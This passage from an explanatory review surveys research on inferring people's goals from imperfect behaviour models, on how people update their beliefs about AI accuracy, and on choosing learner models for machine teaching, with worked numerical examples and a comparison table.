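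The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of only the actions that the machine observed. For example, a person with a particular goal might choose actions within a tiny interval around the observed one with a much higher probability than the model predicts. The interval can be so narrow that the overall difference in behaviour is negligible, yet the machine infers the wrong goal from the observed action. Real people are unlikely to have biases that fit a data set so precisely.

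Hong and colleagues therefore also derive a bound for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how much the person's action probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c describes how sharply the evidence from an action singles out one goal. If c is 4 and the divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most 0.1. Quadrupling the divergence only doubles the limit on the typical error.

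The bound holds only if the action probabilities are strongly log-concave, which means that as the assumed goal varies, the logarithm of an action's probability has a single peak and curves downwards on both sides. Roughly, once a rising reward has made people less likely to take an action, a further rise must not make them more likely to take it. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem in which this natural-sounding condition fails.

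They tested the relationship with simulated people who underestimated randomness, cared too little about later rewards, misjudged the power of a spacecraft's engines or were still learning the task. In every case, small errors in the model accompanied small errors in the inferred goal. The simulated people who were still learning were computer players whose training had stopped early, so this case may not resemble human learning.

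For a more realistic test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model in steps from a near-perfect player towards this imitation, the inferred location of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This was an easy case, because the model moved directly towards the truth. In practice, a researcher might correct one bias but leave another that had been offsetting it, which could make the inference less accurate.

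The bound also applies to the goal itself, not to how well a machine pursues that goal in a new environment, where Hong and colleagues note that a small error can be magnified. This matters for teaching because a robot that exaggerates is deliberately putting people in situations they would not otherwise encounter.

Another approach is to avoid committing to one model of the person. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn which screws count as short. A person points to a 3-centimetre screw. The limit for short screws is close to 3 centimetres if the person deliberately picked the longest one, but it could be much higher if the person picked a short screw at random.

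Their robot assigns probabilities to both the limit and the person's way of teaching, and updates them together. In simulations with 100,000 users, this produced fewer sorting errors than assuming everyone taught the same way. It still did better over time when the robot initially gave the two teaching methods equal probability, even though 90 per cent of users followed one of them. Losey and O'Malley apply the same idea to a robot that teaches people whose way of learning is unknown. The approach works well only if the methods the robot considers include one close to the person's actual method.

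### What people learn about AI systems

In more recent experiments, people learn about an AI system itself. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. After each of the assistant's ten answers per task, participants saw whether it was right and estimated the chance that the next one would be.

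The researchers also asked in advance what participants would believe if the next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. This reveals how firm a person's prior is. Suppose someone gives the assistant a 60 per cent chance of being right and says that this would rise to 64 after a correct answer and fall to 54 after a wrong one. For a Bayesian, this prior is as firm as if it came from nine earlier answers:

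belief after a correct answer = (9 × 0.60 + 1) ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.64

When real answers arrived, participants' beliefs moved only about half as far as this calculation implied (0.52 of the Bayesian step), so they underreacted even relative to priors inferred from their own answers to hypothetical questions. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because people answer such questions carelessly, and errors in the inferred firmness of their priors can make the estimated response look too weak. Many participants' hypothetical answers did not fit any coherent prior.

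The average also includes many reports that did not change at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that these made up 67 per cent of the reports. The reports that did change moved by an average of 0.95 of the Bayesian step. This figure is probably too high as a measure of learning, because leaving out the unchanged reports removes the weakest responses.

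Larger surprises were more likely to change a report, as one would expect of threshold learners. For someone who gives the assistant an 80 per cent chance of being right, a wrong answer is a much bigger surprise than a right one. In the fitted model, the odds that this person's report changes are about 2.2 times as high after a wrong answer as after a right one.

The unchanged reports could also reflect rounding, fatigue or unwillingness to move a slider by two points. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain the low average response, because small changes should eventually add up to one large enough to report, although ten answers may be too few for that. Biswas and colleagues compared 18 models, and the one in which beliefs never change best described 36 per cent of the series. A threshold model best described some of the others, but the researchers' method correctly identified simulated threshold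 learners only 48 per cent of the time.

How a machine should teach depends on which explanation is right. If people always change their beliefs half as much as they should, the machine can compensate by giving them more evidence. If they ignore small surprises, more evidence of the same kind may have no effect, and a summary such as "wrong in seven of the last ten answers" might work better. Biswas and colleagues recommend testing such summaries.

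Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this may only reflect that trusting people give high estimates in every task. But when the researchers left beliefs out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted people's expectations in the next, which general trust cannot explain.

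A system that is good at one task is often good at others, so a Bayesian who expects abilities to go together should carry some of their belief about a system over from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict in treating any carry-over as a departure from rational updating on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. It would be a mistake to keep expecting abilities to go together after this has proved wrong, and there is some evidence that people do. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also overestimated how well the AI would do relative to themselves.

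In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people using a language model's answer to one question to judge how likely it was to succeed on another. These judgements were regular enough for a program to predict. The researchers then tested how well language models performed on the questions people would trust them with. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones.

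A more accurate model can produce worse results because people may trust it on questions it gets wrong. Suppose a weak model can answer 55 of 100 questions correctly, and people use it for 50 of them. It gets 45 of those right and 5 wrong. A stronger model can answer 85 correctly, but after seeing it solve hard problems, people use it for 90 questions, and it gets 76 right and 14 wrong. If each mistake does as much harm as ten correct answers do good, the weak model is the better choice. The comparison by Vafa and colleagues included GPT-4, which is now an old model, so it does not show how well people's expectations match current systems.

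In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested the expectation that mistakes on easy tasks damage trust most. They had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

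The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on complex ones, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Earlier studies had found that people rate a system as less accurate when it fails on easy tasks. Anthis and colleagues may have found a different result because they measured what people were willing to pay rather than how accurate they thought the system was.

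The bids also look like underreaction. If people took the observed success rates at face value, the tool's expected payout would fall from 45 cents after one error to 25 after five, yet bids fell by only 6 cents. A Bayesian who bid the expected payout would change their bid this little only if their prior were as strong as evidence from about 23 earlier diagrams. But participants had to write the instructions for the tool, so their bids also depended on confidence in their own ability. Cautious people may also have bid low regardless of what they had seen.

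The problem becomes harder when the AI system is learning too. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) cites evidence that people teach robots better when they understand how the robot learns. That understanding is hard to gain by watching. For *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who had watched a simple program learn to cross a frozen lake. Some thought it had aims that it did not have, such as reaching the exit safely, although its rewards did not include safety. The interviewers had asked what was going on in the program's "brain", which may have encouraged such answers. In a follow-up with 34 people and more neutral questions, observers again explained a robot's learning in terms of goals, knowledge and decisions.

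A robot can help its teacher by showing what it has learned. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) simulated teaching in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* and found that teachers who received no feedback overestimated how much a robot had learned, particularly when it could not represent the correct rule. They then had people teach a sorting task to a learner that indicated, before each demonstration, where it expected the object to go. This could improve both the teaching and people's estimates of what the learner knew. When a real robot gave the same signal with its gaze, the signal worked better if people knew what the gaze meant.

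### Choosing a learner model

Designers of teaching systems have four main options.

| Learner model | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | The person's prior and their assumptions about noise and change | Predicts steps of the wrong size if these are wrong or if the person under- or overreacts |
| Bayes with a fitted bias | The same, plus enough behaviour to estimate the bias | Mistakes other errors for the chosen bias |
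| Gradient rule | A starting estimate, a learning rate and a measure of error | Predicts too little learning early and too much later if the person's uncertainty falls |
| Learned rule | Plenty of data from similar people in similar conditions | Becomes unreliable with unfamiliar people or unusual observations |

Exact Bayes needs the least behavioural data, but only if the designer knows the person's prior. Asking people hypothetical questions, as Biswas and colleagues did, is an easy way to estimate the prior. In the example with a belief of 60 per cent, exact Bayes predicts a rise of 4 points after a correct answer, and a version with a fitted bias of 0.52 predicts a rise of about 2. If the person is a threshold learner, both predictions will usually be wrong, because the belief they report will either stay the same or change by more than either version predicts.

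Estimating even one adjustable number can require more data than a single person provides. In the grid task, Reddy and colleagues had to estimate only how much weight people gave to the missing landmarks. The correct weight was zero, but the software produced that estimate only after the researchers pooled data from several participants. Pooling was reasonable because they had given everyone the same incomplete map. Natural biases differ between people, so a pooled estimate of them could be wrong for everyone.

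A gradient rule is easier to use because it doesn't need a full prior, and it may be accurate enough once a person's learning rate has settled. It is least suitable for someone new to a task, because their uncertainty is changing fast, and this is also when a teacher's choices matter most.

A learned rule can represent all of these learners, but the pattern has to be learned from data. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, a neural-network model of the user outperformed a fixed model only after enough training. Tian and colleagues warn that their network can also fit errors that have nothing to do with learning. For example, if a person moves clumsily because they plan only a few seconds ahead, the network may model the clumsiness as the result of false beliefs about the robot, and the robot may then try to correct beliefs the person doesn't hold. Tian and colleagues suggest combining learned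 models with cognitive ones and starting from models already trained on other people.

A machine could also consider several learner models and keep updating the probability of each, as Losey and O'Malley propose, but it can tell the models apart only through observations for which their predictions differ. A Bayesian learner with a first learning rate of 0.8 is easy to distinguish from a gradient learner with a rate of 0.3 at the first observation, but by the third their rates are almost the same. If the machine doesn't know how firm the person's prior is, even the first observation may not help, because a Bayesian learner with a firmer prior could also start at 0.3. That learner's rate would fall to 0.23 at the second observation, while the gradient learner's would stay at 0.3. If the error at that observation were 10, their estimates would move by 2.3 and 3, and a slider or a hand movement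 may be too imprecise to show the difference.
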